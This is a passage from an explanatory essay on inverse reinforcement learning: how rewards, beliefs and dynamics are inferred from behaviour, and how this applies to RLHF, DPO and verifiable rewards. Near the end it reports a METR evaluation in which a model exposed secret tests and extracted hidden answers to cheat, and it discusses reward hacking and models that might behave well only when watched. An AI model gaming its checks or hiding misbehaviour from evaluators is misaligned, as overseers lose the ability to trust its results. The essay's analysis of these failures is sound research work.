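The test was a navigation task on a satellite image divided into squares. On open ground, a move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise slipped to the left or right. In forest it succeeded only 30% of the time, so a short cut through the trees could take longer than a detour. The reward depended on the brightness of the square, which favoured roads, and on whether the square was the goal. The demonstrator was a simulated Boltzmann agent.

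SERD had to estimate two reward weights and 45 parameters for the dynamics, starting from an estimate of the dynamics made by counting observed transitions. The researchers compared it with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which kept the counted dynamics fixed, and with relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates its gradient from sampled trajectories. SERD predicted new demonstrations better than both, came closer to the true policy and needed far fewer demonstrations. It also estimated the dynamics better than counting did. When the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to a second satellite image, SERD again gave the best predictions.

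These gains depended on the structure of the task. The learner knew which squares were forest, assumed that a northward move worked the same way in all of them, and had only two reward weights to adjust. A demonstrator who walks around a forest leaves few records of moves inside it, but the detour is evidence that those moves are unreliable, because the weight on brightness also has to fit the demonstrator's behaviour on the rest of the map. The courier's log has only one road share to fit, and for any value of p estimated from the counts, some c fits it perfectly. A joint estimate is therefore the same as estimating p from the counts first and then inferring the reward.

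The experiments also don't test the most interesting case, in which the demonstrator is mistaken about the world. Herman and colleagues suggest that comparing P_A with P could one day produce policies better than the expert's, just as the learner that recognised the courier's false belief would do better than the courier.

Benac and colleagues also object that this kind of gradient search can get stuck at a poor solution. They ran the method with a known reward and counted how often the fitted dynamics contradicted the demonstrator's choices, for example by making an avoided action look better than one the demonstrator took. The method averaged about three contradictions on their grid and twelve in the random worlds. Their own method had none, but it rules them out by design. They also extended it to learn the reward, and report performance comparable to when it is given the true reward.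 Good performance in the original task is limited evidence that the learned reward and dynamics are correct, because a learner can act well there with the wrong split between the two.

### Estimating the dynamics first

Economists more often estimate P from the logged transitions first, then infer the reward under rational expectations, the assumption that the demonstrator believes this P. On the courier's line, the assumption picks the point where p equals the real success rate. It is an identifying assumption, meaning it gives a unique answer where the data alone do not. For the original courier, who judges the bridge correctly, this answer is right. With 1,000 logged trips, the standard error of c is about 0.13, compared with 0.07 if the learner knows p exactly, because errors in the estimated success rate carry over into the reward. For the mistaken courier, the procedure gives c = 0,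 and more data only makes the learner more confident in it.

The learner can't tell from the log which courier it is watching, so the assumption of rational expectations needs other support. The usual argument is that people learn from experience. The mistaken courier still crosses the bridge on 269 trips in a thousand and gets through on about 242 of them, so anyone who kept count would soon drop the belief that it works only 70% of the time. But a mistaken courier who always chose the option that seemed best would never cross, because the bridge seems to be worth only 7, and so would never discover the mistake. The assumption is least secure for actions that people avoid, which also have the fewest transitions in the log.

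### Model-free methods

A learner can also avoid estimating P. In *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013) propose two methods that use only logged states and actions, without a simulator or extra trials.

Their reward-based method, LRP, relies on the fact that the Q-function of a fixed policy is linear in the reward: doubling the reward doubles every value. Let f(s, a) be the features of the reward and g(s, a) the features of the Q-function, with weights w_R and w_Q. A standard technique called least-squares temporal differences gives

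w_Q = A⁻¹Z w_R

A = Σ g(sₜ, aₜ)[g(sₜ, aₜ) − γg(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁)]ᵀ

Z = Σ g(sₜ, aₜ) f(sₜ, aₜ)ᵀ

The sums use consecutive steps in the log instead of the transition probabilities. The learner computes A and Z once, then chooses the reward weights that make the logged actions most probable under a Boltzmann policy. This problem is concave, so a gradient search can't get stuck at a local optimum.

The other method, LPO, fits w_Q to the actions directly and leaves out the reward and the next states. Although it comes from inverse reinforcement learning, it seems close to behavioural cloning with a logistic classifier. The fitted values predict the demonstrator's actions, but they don't show how much of an action's value comes from the reward and how much from the states that follow.

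Both methods did well on blackjack, a 32 by 32 grid and noughts and crosses, often in comparison with methods that were given the dynamics. LRP had the smallest loss of any method in blackjack, and LPO was slightly ahead on the grid when demonstrations were scarce. In noughts and crosses, the demonstrator played a perfectly safe strategy against an opponent who moved at random. The learned policies won more often against random opponents than the demonstrator did, and never lost to a perfect opponent.

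The scores measure how well the policies played, always under the original dynamics, and don't test whether the inferred rewards were right. A demonstrator's false beliefs can mislead LRP as easily as the two-step approach. LRP doesn't write down P, but it still assumes that the demonstrator knows it, because it calculates values from what happened after each logged action. If the mistaken courier's bridge trips succeeded 90% of the time, LRP values the bridge at 9 and infers that c = 0.

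### Beliefs about things the demonstrator cannot see

The demonstrators discussed so far could see the full state. An animal looking for food often can't, so its choices depend on its beliefs about how the world generally works and what is probably true right now. Inverse rational control, the approach behind the firefly study mentioned earlier, infers both kinds of belief along with the reward.

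*Inverse Rational Control* (Wu, Schrater and Pitkow, 2018) uses a simulated animal that moves between two feeding boxes. Food appears and disappears inside them at random, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether it contains food. Pressing a button opens a box. The animal keeps a probability that each box contains food and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule whenever time passes or it sees a colour. If we treat the probabilities as the state, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, called a belief MDP. The animal follows a Boltzmann policy in this MDP.

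The researchers gave the animal false assumptions about how the boxes work. At one box, food appears in 15% of time steps when the box is empty and disappears in 5% when it contains food, but the animal thinks the rates are 20% and 10%. It therefore overestimates the chance of food just after emptying the box. After three steps, without information from the light, it puts the probability at 44%, when the true figure is 37%. From the ninth step onwards, it slightly underestimates the probability.

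This kind of timing helps separate beliefs from costs. A high cost of pressing the button makes the animal reluctant at every moment, while a false belief about refilling makes it return too early or too late. The learner also knows the layout of the task and which parameters could be wrong. In the example, it has to infer six numbers about the world, as well as the costs of travelling and pressing, the benefit of resting, and the amount of noise in the choices. The value of food is fixed at 1 to set the unit.

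The fitting method, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two calculations. The learner first uses its current guess at these numbers to work out what the animal probably believed at each moment, given the colours it saw and the actions it took. It then adjusts the numbers to make those beliefs and actions more probable. Wu and colleagues report that this recovered both the internal model and the rewards of their simulated animals. However, those animals planned as the learner assumed, their internal models had the right structure, and the learner saw the same colours as they did. A real animal might misread the light or not understand that food can disappear.

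### Different dynamics for the demonstrator and the learner

Sometimes the demonstrator has correct beliefs about its own dynamics, but the learner's dynamics are different. For example, a driver may know one car perfectly while the learner has to drive another. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) studies a learner that knows its own dynamics but not the demonstrator's, and sees only how often the demonstrator visits each state.

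The standard maximum entropy learner tries to visit each state as often as the demonstrator did, so it also reproduces outcomes that the demonstrator reached through bad luck. Suppose a courier can either try to cross a bridge or abandon the parcel. The courier always tries to cross, but loses 10% of parcels because the bridge is shut. If the bridge never shuts for the learner, it must deliberately abandon 10% of its parcels to match the courier's loss rate.

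Viano and colleagues bound the damage. Let d be the largest difference between the two worlds for any state and action, measured by adding up the differences in the next-state probabilities. Compared with a learner that sees demonstrations from its own world, the loss is at most

γ |R|max d / (1 − γ)²

where |R|max is the size of the largest reward. With rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and d = 0.02, the bound is 1.8, when total rewards range from −10 to 10. At d = 0.2, as in the bridge example, it is 18, which rules out very little. The same formula shows how accurate a simulator has to be if the learner builds one of the demonstrator's world and trains there.

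Viano and colleagues' remedy adds an imaginary opponent, who takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. The learner must match the demonstrator's visits despite this opponent. In the bridge example, an opponent who takes over on 10% of trips and abandons the parcel accounts for all the failures. The learner can then cross every time in training, and it does the same in its real world, where there is no opponent. They prove that in a three-state problem of this kind the loss disappears when 1 − α is exactly d/2.

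The experiments used grids where a share of moves, up to 20% for the demonstrator and 10% for the learner, ended in a random square. The standard learner got worse as the demonstrator's world became noisier, while the robust learner's performance stayed close to that of a learner that knew the true reward. The robust learner did slightly worse when the demonstrator's world had little noise, because its added protection was unnecessary there. The main comparison also somewhat overstates its performance, since it uses the best of several opponent strengths. Choosing the strength in practice requires a rough idea of how different the two worlds are. The robust learner's general guarantee is weaker than the standard learner's, so the case for using it rests on the special example and the experiments.

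### Goals, mistakes and simplicity

All these methods assume that the demonstrator plans sensibly, apart from possibly holding a false belief or choosing noisily. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if we drop that assumption and rely on simplicity to pick the right explanation of the demonstrator's behavior.

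They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward R and a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's beliefs, biases and mistakes. To make the task easier, they assume that the learner knows the dynamics and the person's policy, which is exactly what the person would do in every situation. A pair is compatible if its planner turns its reward into that policy.

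Without further assumptions, every reward is compatible with every policy, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. The learner also can't guarantee a loss below half of the largest loss that any policy could suffer, since some possible reward makes its loss at least that large whatever it does. For example, if a courier might love the road or hate it equally strongly, a learner that tosses a coin to decide whether to take it suffers half of the largest possible loss in either case.

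Results like this usually lose their force once we prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. They then point to three pairs that are absurd but simple. For a courier who always takes the road, they would be:

- a courier who wants nothing and takes the road out of habit;
- a courier who gets a point for choosing the road and never looks further ahead;
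- a courier who loses a point for choosing the road and always picks the worst option.

The proof that these pairs are simple starts from the simplest compatible pair. A short program can apply its planner to its reward to get the policy, and a few more lines turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs. Each absurd pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest pair. A similar argument applies to the sensible explanation, because reversing its reward and having the planner reverse it back before planning produces the same policy. The reversed pair describes a courier who wants parcels to get lost but reliably delivers them, and it is almost as simple as the pair describing a courier who wants to deliver them.

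Watching the person in more environments doesn't help, because the policy already covers every environment. In the earlier example, the learner could infer the reward from the second bridge only because it assumed the person planned the same way at both bridges.

A preference for simplicity will mislead the learner only if the sensible pair is also clearly more complex than the absurd ones, which remains a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by arguing that human irrationality would take a lot of detail to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the size of every such effect. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some change their minds when they hear an argument, so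 a sensible pair seems to include choices that the policy doesn't determine.

I find this plausible but less decisive than the proofs. An explanation that is "almost as simple" can still be much less probable, because a simplicity prior typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If reversing the reward twice takes ten extra bits, the courier who wants to deliver parcels is still about 1,000 times as probable as the one who wants to lose them. The number of extra bits depends on the programming language, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

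The absurd pairs may also contain more correct information than they seem to. The shortest program for the courier's habit might compare the routes using p = 0.7 and c = 2, then label the result a habit. In that case, choosing the shortest program recovers the right numbers, and the learner lacks only a way to tell which of them are goals.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't solve this. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length leaves the absurd pairs about as simple as before. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similarly complex would exclude the three pairs, but a combination that uses one absurd pair in half of the states and another in the rest could still meet this requirement.

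The problem becomes more serious if the learner can influence the person. Suppose a manipulative advertisement makes people buy a product. One compatible pair describes rational people who want the product, and another describes people whose judgement the advertisement has overridden. A learner that gives the first explanation even a small probability may prefer to manipulate people into wanting things that are easy to provide.

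### What can separate the reward from the belief

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and propose looking for the smallest sufficient set. Some candidate assumptions are quite modest.

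One is that a person's planning stays the same from task to task. The learner can then study it where the reward is known and use the result where it isn't, as Reddy and colleagues did with inverse soft Q-learning. Suppose the mistaken courier also carries parcels worth 5 and takes the road on 38% of those trips. The two shares give

10(1 − p) − c = 1 and 5(1 − p) − c = −0.5

and the only solution is p = 0.7 and c = 2. With 1,000 trips of each kind, the standard errors are about 0.02 for p and 0.15 for c. A courier who knew the true p and didn't mind the delay would have taken the road on 62% of the cheaper trips.

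This calculation assumes β = 1. The learner couldn't estimate β by observing more parcel values, because the log of the ratio between the two shares is always β(1 − p)D − βc, so the data determine only the products β(1 − p) and βc. A second task without the bridge would make β identifiable. If the courier chooses between the road and various sums of money, with known values on the same scale as the parcels, the choices depend on β and c but not on any belief about the bridge. The learner can then use the original trips to solve for p.

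Shared structure is another modest assumption. The satellite-map learner assumed that all forest squares behave alike, and the foraging learner assumed that the animal understood the layout of its task. These assumptions replaced hundreds of free parameters with a few, which left enough evidence to estimate the rest. They can be wrong, but researchers can often check them without knowing what the demonstrator wants.

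Evidence about beliefs can also come from outside the choices we are trying to explain. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand that only one unlikely holding could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want his money and think the odds favor her, or she may want to flatter him by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites, but each fits the call when paired with the right belief. Reading the procedure in Alice's head would show which reward she has, provided we could tell what its parts refer to. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would also help.

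Rebuilding the bridge does the same for the courier. Once everyone knows it never closes, a road share of 12% implies c = 2, and the earlier share of 73% then implies that the courier used to believe p = 0.7. The learner still has to assume that the courier trusts the rebuilt bridge to stay open and dislikes delay as much as before. A courier with no goals, who follows one habit before the rebuilding and another after it, would leave the same log.

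## Which part is missing when language models and AI agents are trained

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as an MDP in which the state is the text so far and an action is the next token. The dynamics append that token to the text. If the state is "The color of the sky" and the model picks "is", the next state is "The color of the sky is" with probability 1. The task ends when the model picks an end token or reaches the length limit.

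Text generation has known dynamics P but no known reward R, because no formula measures how helpful a reply is or how good a summary is. Sun and van der Schaar therefore classify text generation as M\R.

The classification changes once something other than the model adds to the text, such as the output of a command that a coding agent runs or a user's answer to a chatbot. The next state then depends on files, people and websites that the model can't fully see, so the dynamics are unknown too. Sun and van der Schaar list the dynamics as known for mathematical reasoning and unknown for robot control and the video game Dota 2, and an agent with tools seems to belong with the second group. It often has simulator access, because its developers can restart a coding sandbox thousands of times, but they can't restart an interaction with a real customer after the agent has sent an email.

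| Training stage | Evidence | Dynamics | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Text that people wrote | Known for a single reply, but not needed | Unknown, and not inferred |
| Learning from comparisons | Judgements of which reply is better | Known for a single reply | Unknown, inferred from the judgements |
| Training on tests or graders | Scores | Known for a single reply | Written down |
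| Agents with tools, users or the web | Any of the above | Unknown, though the learner can often practise | Depends on the evidence |

### Pretraining and fine-tuning as cloning

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller set of good examples. Both stages minimise the log loss, so Sun and van der Schaar treat them as behavioural cloning.

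Unlike ordinary cloning, pretraining also teaches a model part of the dynamics, because the training text includes both sides of conversations and the output of computer programs. For a chatbot, the user's next message is part of the environment, so a model that has learned to predict such messages has a rough estimate of the dynamics P from logged data.

Small errors can compound, as with any cloned policy. The usual remedy is to expose the learner to its own mistakes. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) doubt that the argument for this remedy applies directly to language models, because a model can't delete a token it has written. But it can write a correction, and models trained to reason often do.

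### Learning from comparisons

Writing an ideal reply takes time, and people are often better at choosing between two replies than at writing one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators therefore see a prompt x with two replies, y₁ and y₂, and pick the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, treats each choice as evidence about a reward r:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

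This is a Boltzmann policy with two actions and β = 1. The learner fits a reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, to maximize the probability of the recorded choices.

The formula depends only on the difference between the rewards. If we add 7 to the reward of every reply to one prompt, no probability changes, so even unlimited comparisons determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt. They also don't determine how the reward is divided among the tokens, because the annotator judges the whole reply.

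Demonstrations from a Boltzmann writer with β = 1 would leave the same ambiguity. Because the dynamics are certain, these demonstrations would also show only how much the writer prefers one whole reply to another.

With limited data, demonstrations and comparisons differ a great deal as evidence about rewards. Suppose a prompt has four possible replies with rewards of 3, 2, −3 and −4. In 1,000 demonstrations, the two bad replies would appear about twice and once, which gives the learner almost no evidence of which is worse. If the writer always gave the best reply, the other three would never appear. With 1,000 comparisons between the two bad replies, the learner could estimate the difference in their rewards with a standard error of 0.07.

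Comparisons can also separate the reward from the demonstrator's beliefs. Suppose we ask the courier to compare outcomes instead of routes. On-time delivery is worth 10 and late delivery 8, so the courier prefers on-time delivery 88% of the time. From that rate we can recover the delay penalty, log(0.88 / 0.12) ≈ 2. Comparing outcomes doesn't involve the bridge, so a courier who is wrong about how often it works gives the same answers as one who is right.

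This advantage disappears when annotators have to guess the outcome. Suppose an annotator values working code at 10 and broken code at 0, can't run either of two programs, and thinks the first works with probability 0.9 and the second with probability 0.7. The annotator's answers then imply that the first program is worth 2 more, even if it is the one that fails. The reward model learns this mixture of values and beliefs as if it were all reward.

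Some comparisons give very little information. The courier would prefer a lost parcel to an on-time delivery only about once in 22,000 comparisons, so a few hundred answers could show that the difference is large but not how large. Sun and van der Schaar describe methods that choose which pairs to show annotators, using a measure of information that weights each pair by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that the first reply wins. The weight is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.10 for on-time against late delivery, and 0.00005 for on-time delivery against a lost parcel.

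The unknown constants do not matter when a language model writes a single reply, because they raise or lower the scores of all its options equally. In a conversation, however, they can distort training. Suppose a reward model scores every reply to a grateful message 3 points too high. If training adds up the scores of successive replies, the language model gains by opening with a reply that is 2 points worse but makes the user say thank you. Comparing whole conversations that start from the same message would avoid this.

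Bradley–Terry also assumes that a single reward explains all the annotators' preferences. Suppose three annotators rank replies A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, and no reward function can produce that cycle. Swamy and colleagues consider the assumption unreasonable for data pooled across annotators, although they use it for most of their analysis. Sun and van der Schaar review alternatives, including separate rewards for different users and training for the group that the model serves worst.

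### Skipping the reward model

Once it has a reward model, RLHF trains the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − κ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and κ sets the penalty for moving. (Most papers call this weight β, but it acts like the inverse of the β used here.) The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / κ) / Z(x)

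where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives

r(x, y) = κ log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + κ log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this to fit the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

DPO's implicit reward is a version of the log-policy reward from the discussion of identifiability. In the courier example, that reward couldn't predict behaviour after the bridge changed. This problem doesn't arise for single replies, because appending a token always works the same way, but it does arise for agents whose tools and websites change.

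The two-stage method therefore seems to have no advantage. Swamy and colleagues prove that RLHF and direct fitting give the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of rewards and optimisation is perfect in both methods. Neither training a reward model nor sampling new replies for it to score can add information to the comparisons.

In practice, the two-stage method often works better. Swamy and colleagues tested this by training Pythia, a family of open language models, to summarise online posts. They used the same starting model, data and DPO optimiser for both methods. For the direct method, they ran DPO on the human comparisons. For the two-stage method, they trained a reward model on those comparisons, sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries for each post.

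With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage method's win rate was about 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed roughly the same with smaller fractions of the training data. A two-stage round also improved a policy that had already been through direct DPO, without any new human judgements. Nearly tripling the number of prompts in the two-stage method barely helped, so the amount of sampled text doesn't seem to explain the gap.

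Their preferred explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. In their maze example, a learner can work out the reward from a few comparisons that favour reaching the goal without walking through walls, but to learn the policy directly, it needs evidence about the right direction in every square. If training finds simple reward functions more easily, the two-stage method only has to consider policies that are optimal for some simple reward.

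If this explanation is right, the gap should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tried two such tasks. For two-word summaries, the second stage added about one percentage point at most. They also replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, a score based on how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary. A learner that could compute this score for every post would need the reference summaries, and could simply copy them. The second stage added nothing in this task. Both results fit the prediction, though a two-word summary also leaves little room for any method to improve.

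### Is judging really the easier part?

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) disputes one version of this explanation, in which DPO's implicit reward is less accurate because the model has to learn to write good replies as well as judge them. The paper proves that a model can rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while its chance of writing a correct answer rises by a factor of at most exp(δ/κ). For example, if the original model succeeds once in a billion attempts and δ is five times κ, the new model can rank all the answers correctly and still succeed at most about 148 times in a billion.

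They also trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit reward model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit one, even though the implicit model couldn't produce any correct cycles.

Razin and colleagues think the implicit reward depends too much on exact wording. Raising the probability of one sentence can lower the probability of another with the same meaning, whereas an explicit reward model works from an internal representation that the two sentences largely share. In one test, models learned to prefer replies that agreed with a statement. Both kinds of reward model were always right on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit kind was still always right, but the implicit kind was right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.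 With ordinary chat data, the implicit kind was also worse on paraphrases and translations, but it did as well or better when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

The Hamiltonian result counts against the idea that difficulty in writing always makes the implicit reward hard to learn. But it doesn't explain why Swamy and colleagues' gap disappeared in both of their special tasks. Each of the two explanations could account for part of the gap.

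*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out whether RLHF or DPO should perform better when the policy, the reward model or both are too limited. With unlimited data, RLHF does at least as well as DPO if the reward model can represent the true reward but the policy can't represent the best behaviour. DPO does at least as well as RLHF if the policy is flexible enough but the reward model isn't. The second case is realistic, since one well-known system from 2022 paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion. If both are too limited, either method can perform better.

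With limited data, RLHF can outperform DPO even when both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model fitted to use only a few features can achieve an error of order k log d / n. For 10,000 features, 10 relevant ones and 100,000 comparisons, these are 0.1 and 0.0009, ignoring constants. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new way to use a learned reward, cites this result as motivation but cautions that such constructions are stylised and don't show that learning a reward first is always better.

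### Learning a reward from expert answers

Many tasks have plenty of expert answers but no comparisons between answers and no automatic check. Supervised fine-tuning can copy the answers, but the experts' reasoning is usually missing. This resembles learning from a video without seeing the actions. To make an expert's answer as probable as possible, the learner would have to add up the probabilities of every line of reasoning that could lead to that answer, which is impractical.

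*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses inverse reinforcement learning instead. Its reward gradient has the same form as in the maximum entropy method, but a critic replaces the fixed list of features. The critic compares an expert's answer with the learner's answer to the same question, writes out its reasoning, and identifies which one it judges to be the expert's. The learner earns a reward when the critic picks the wrong one. The same language model serves as both critic and learner.

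Like GAIL's classifier, the critic does no better than chance once the learner matches the expert, and its random verdicts made training unstable. Cai and colleagues therefore let the critic declare a tie, which gives both it and the learner a partial reward. They also train the critic on old answers so that it can still detect the learner's earlier mistakes.

The method, RARO, was tested on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems, and the third task is writing poems, which GPT-5 judges. The models had 1.5 billion parameters for Countdown and 7 billion for the other two tasks.

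| Method | Countdown accuracy | DeepMath accuracy | Poems that beat the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Best other method without a check | 40.4% | 49.3% | 5.1% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with an automatic check | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

On Countdown, RARO did almost as well as training with an automatic check, but on DeepMath it scored about nine points lower. Its models also learned to try combinations, check them and backtrack from wrong ones, although the expert answers didn't demonstrate this. With twice as many reasoning tokens as in training, RARO's Countdown score rose to 61.3%, while the score for fine-tuning stayed at 40.7%.

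The results show that the reward is useful for training, but they don't show what the experts valued. Cai and colleagues list a more interpretable reward as future work. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also learns a reward from demonstrations and treats ranking a model's finished answers as a second use for such rewards.

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) produces a reward that people can read. A language model proposes reward functions as computer code, and an evolutionary search keeps and modifies those that best explain the expert's behaviour. One test environment was AndroidWorld, where agents carry out tasks in phone apps, so this is inverse reinforcement learning for an agent whose dynamics nobody has written down. The researchers report accurate rewards and strong policies. A person can read the code and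 reject a reward that is obviously wrong, but several plausible programs may still fit the same demonstrations.

### Rewards that someone has written down

For mathematics and programming, developers often use an automatic check as the reward, such as comparing the final answer with a stored one or running a set of tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For a single reply, the learner has both R and P, which is in principle the easiest of the four settings. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, learned largely from such right-or-wrong signals.

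The learner knows R exactly, but the check that defines R may still differ from what the developers want. If the reward is 1 for passing every test, a correct program earns it, and so does one that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs.

A higher score after training doesn't prove that the check taught the intended skill either. Sun and van der Schaar cite studies in which even spurious rewards made models considerably better at mathematics. They suggest that much of the benefit came from learning a useful format, such as writing out long solutions or using code.

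*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) requires a good check to be accurate, take much less work than producing an answer, and stay reliable when a model is trained hard to pass it. Human raters, learned reward models and language models acting as judges all fail its third requirement. The paper's simulation picks the highest-scoring of N answers, using a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. With N = 4,096, the gain in quality is half what a perfect score would achieve.

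In that simulation, choosing from more answers always helps, though less than it should. In 2023, Gao and colleagues found a worse pattern with real reward models, in which the learned score kept rising as training continued, while true quality rose at first and then fell. This can happen when the highest-scoring answers exploit errors in the score.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* counts running a program as a robust check. The execution may be robust, but someone also has to choose the tests and keep the answers from the model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

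METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it notes that the wording of instructions can also affect how often models cheat. METR defines cheating as raising the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

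| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The first and last rows differ only in the rule for scoring the model's behaviour, and that changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It believes that the model's software skills are not far beyond those of its competitors, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend.

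This was an evaluation, but a developer who trains on similar tasks faces the same choice. Rewarding successful exploits as passes trains the model to look for them. Scoring detected cheating as failure helps only as far as the detector works, and it rewards cheating that the detector misses. The designers' knowledge of the dynamics also matters, because they can't forbid a route to the hidden tests if they don't know the route exists.

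Several methods treat the written reward as incomplete. Inverse reward design, for example, uses it only as evidence of what the designer intended. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines an automatic check, which rewards correct answers, with a classifier trained on human demonstrations, which rewards producing them in a way that resembles a person's work. In three domains, this matched the accuracy gains from the check alone and reduced reward hacking, meaning high scores that don't reflect the intended skill. The method needs both a check and a moderate number of demonstrations, and training can be unstable. The choice of features also determines which aspects of human work the model copies.

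Less cheating in the logs wouldn't by itself show that a model had stopped wanting to cheat. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. It would worry if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. A model that doesn't want to cheat and one that cheats only when it expects to get away with it would produce the same logs whenever they believe someone is watching. Telling them apart requires observing the second model when it believes no one is watching, but METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment.

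## Is an unknown reward the more serious gap for AI objectives?

A robot courier that wrongly believes the bridge works only half the time can discover its mistake by trying to cross. If the belief were true, the robot would have about a 1% chance of getting through on at least nine of its first ten trips, so nine successes are strong evidence against it. A robot that wrongly believes nobody minds a delay gets no such correction, because it takes the road every day and every parcel arrives late, as it predicted.

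This contrast supports an argument that the reward is the more serious thing to be missing when people give objectives to AI systems:

1. Wrong dynamics produce failed predictions, which a learner can detect.
2. No observation of the environment alone shows that a reward is wrong.
3. A stronger optimiser exploits errors in its reward more.
4. More capability therefore tends to close the gap in the dynamics but not the gap in the reward.

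### Predictions that the learner never tests

A learner can discover that a prediction is wrong only by acting to test it and seeing the result. A courier who underrates a bridge and so never crosses it will never discover the error. Exploration solves this problem when mistakes do little harm.

Some mistakes can happen only once, which makes their probability hard to learn by trial and error. Suppose the bridge collapses on one crossing in a thousand and destroys the robot. A learner needs about 3,000 safe crossings to be 95% confident that the collapse rate is below one in a thousand, but at that rate a robot has an even chance of being lost within 700. A company with many robots can pool their records, and engineers can inspect the bridge. Neither helps much with an untried action that affects the whole world at once.

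The premise therefore holds when a learner encounters the dynamics often and can recover from its mistakes about them. It is weakest for rare and irreversible outcomes, which are also what people worry about most.

### Evidence about the reward

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) distinguish two sources of a designer's uncertainty. Some of it is empirical, because the designer doesn't know certain facts about the world. The rest comes from specification, since even someone who understands how the world works needs time and effort to write it down as a program. Uncertainty about the dynamics can be of both kinds. They treat uncertainty about the reward as purely a matter of specification, because they assume designers could write down their own preferences if they had enough time.

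For the learner, though, what the designer wants is a fact to find out, and the environment contains some evidence about it. Marklund and colleagues note that people have spent a long time improving the state of the world, so that state is evidence of their preferences. Evolution has also fitted people's needs to their surroundings. People want oxygen, for example, and the air contains it, although nobody chose the level. The premise is therefore too strong if "the environment" includes places where people have lived. But to use this evidence, the learner has to know how the world came to be as it is, because human activity has produced things nobody wanted, such as smog, as well as things people did want, such as parks.

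People can also give feedback. A customer's complaint about a late parcel is evidence against the belief that nobody minds. How far the learner should revise that belief depends on its model of the customer. If half of the customers who mind never complain, a learner that takes silence as satisfaction will miss that half.

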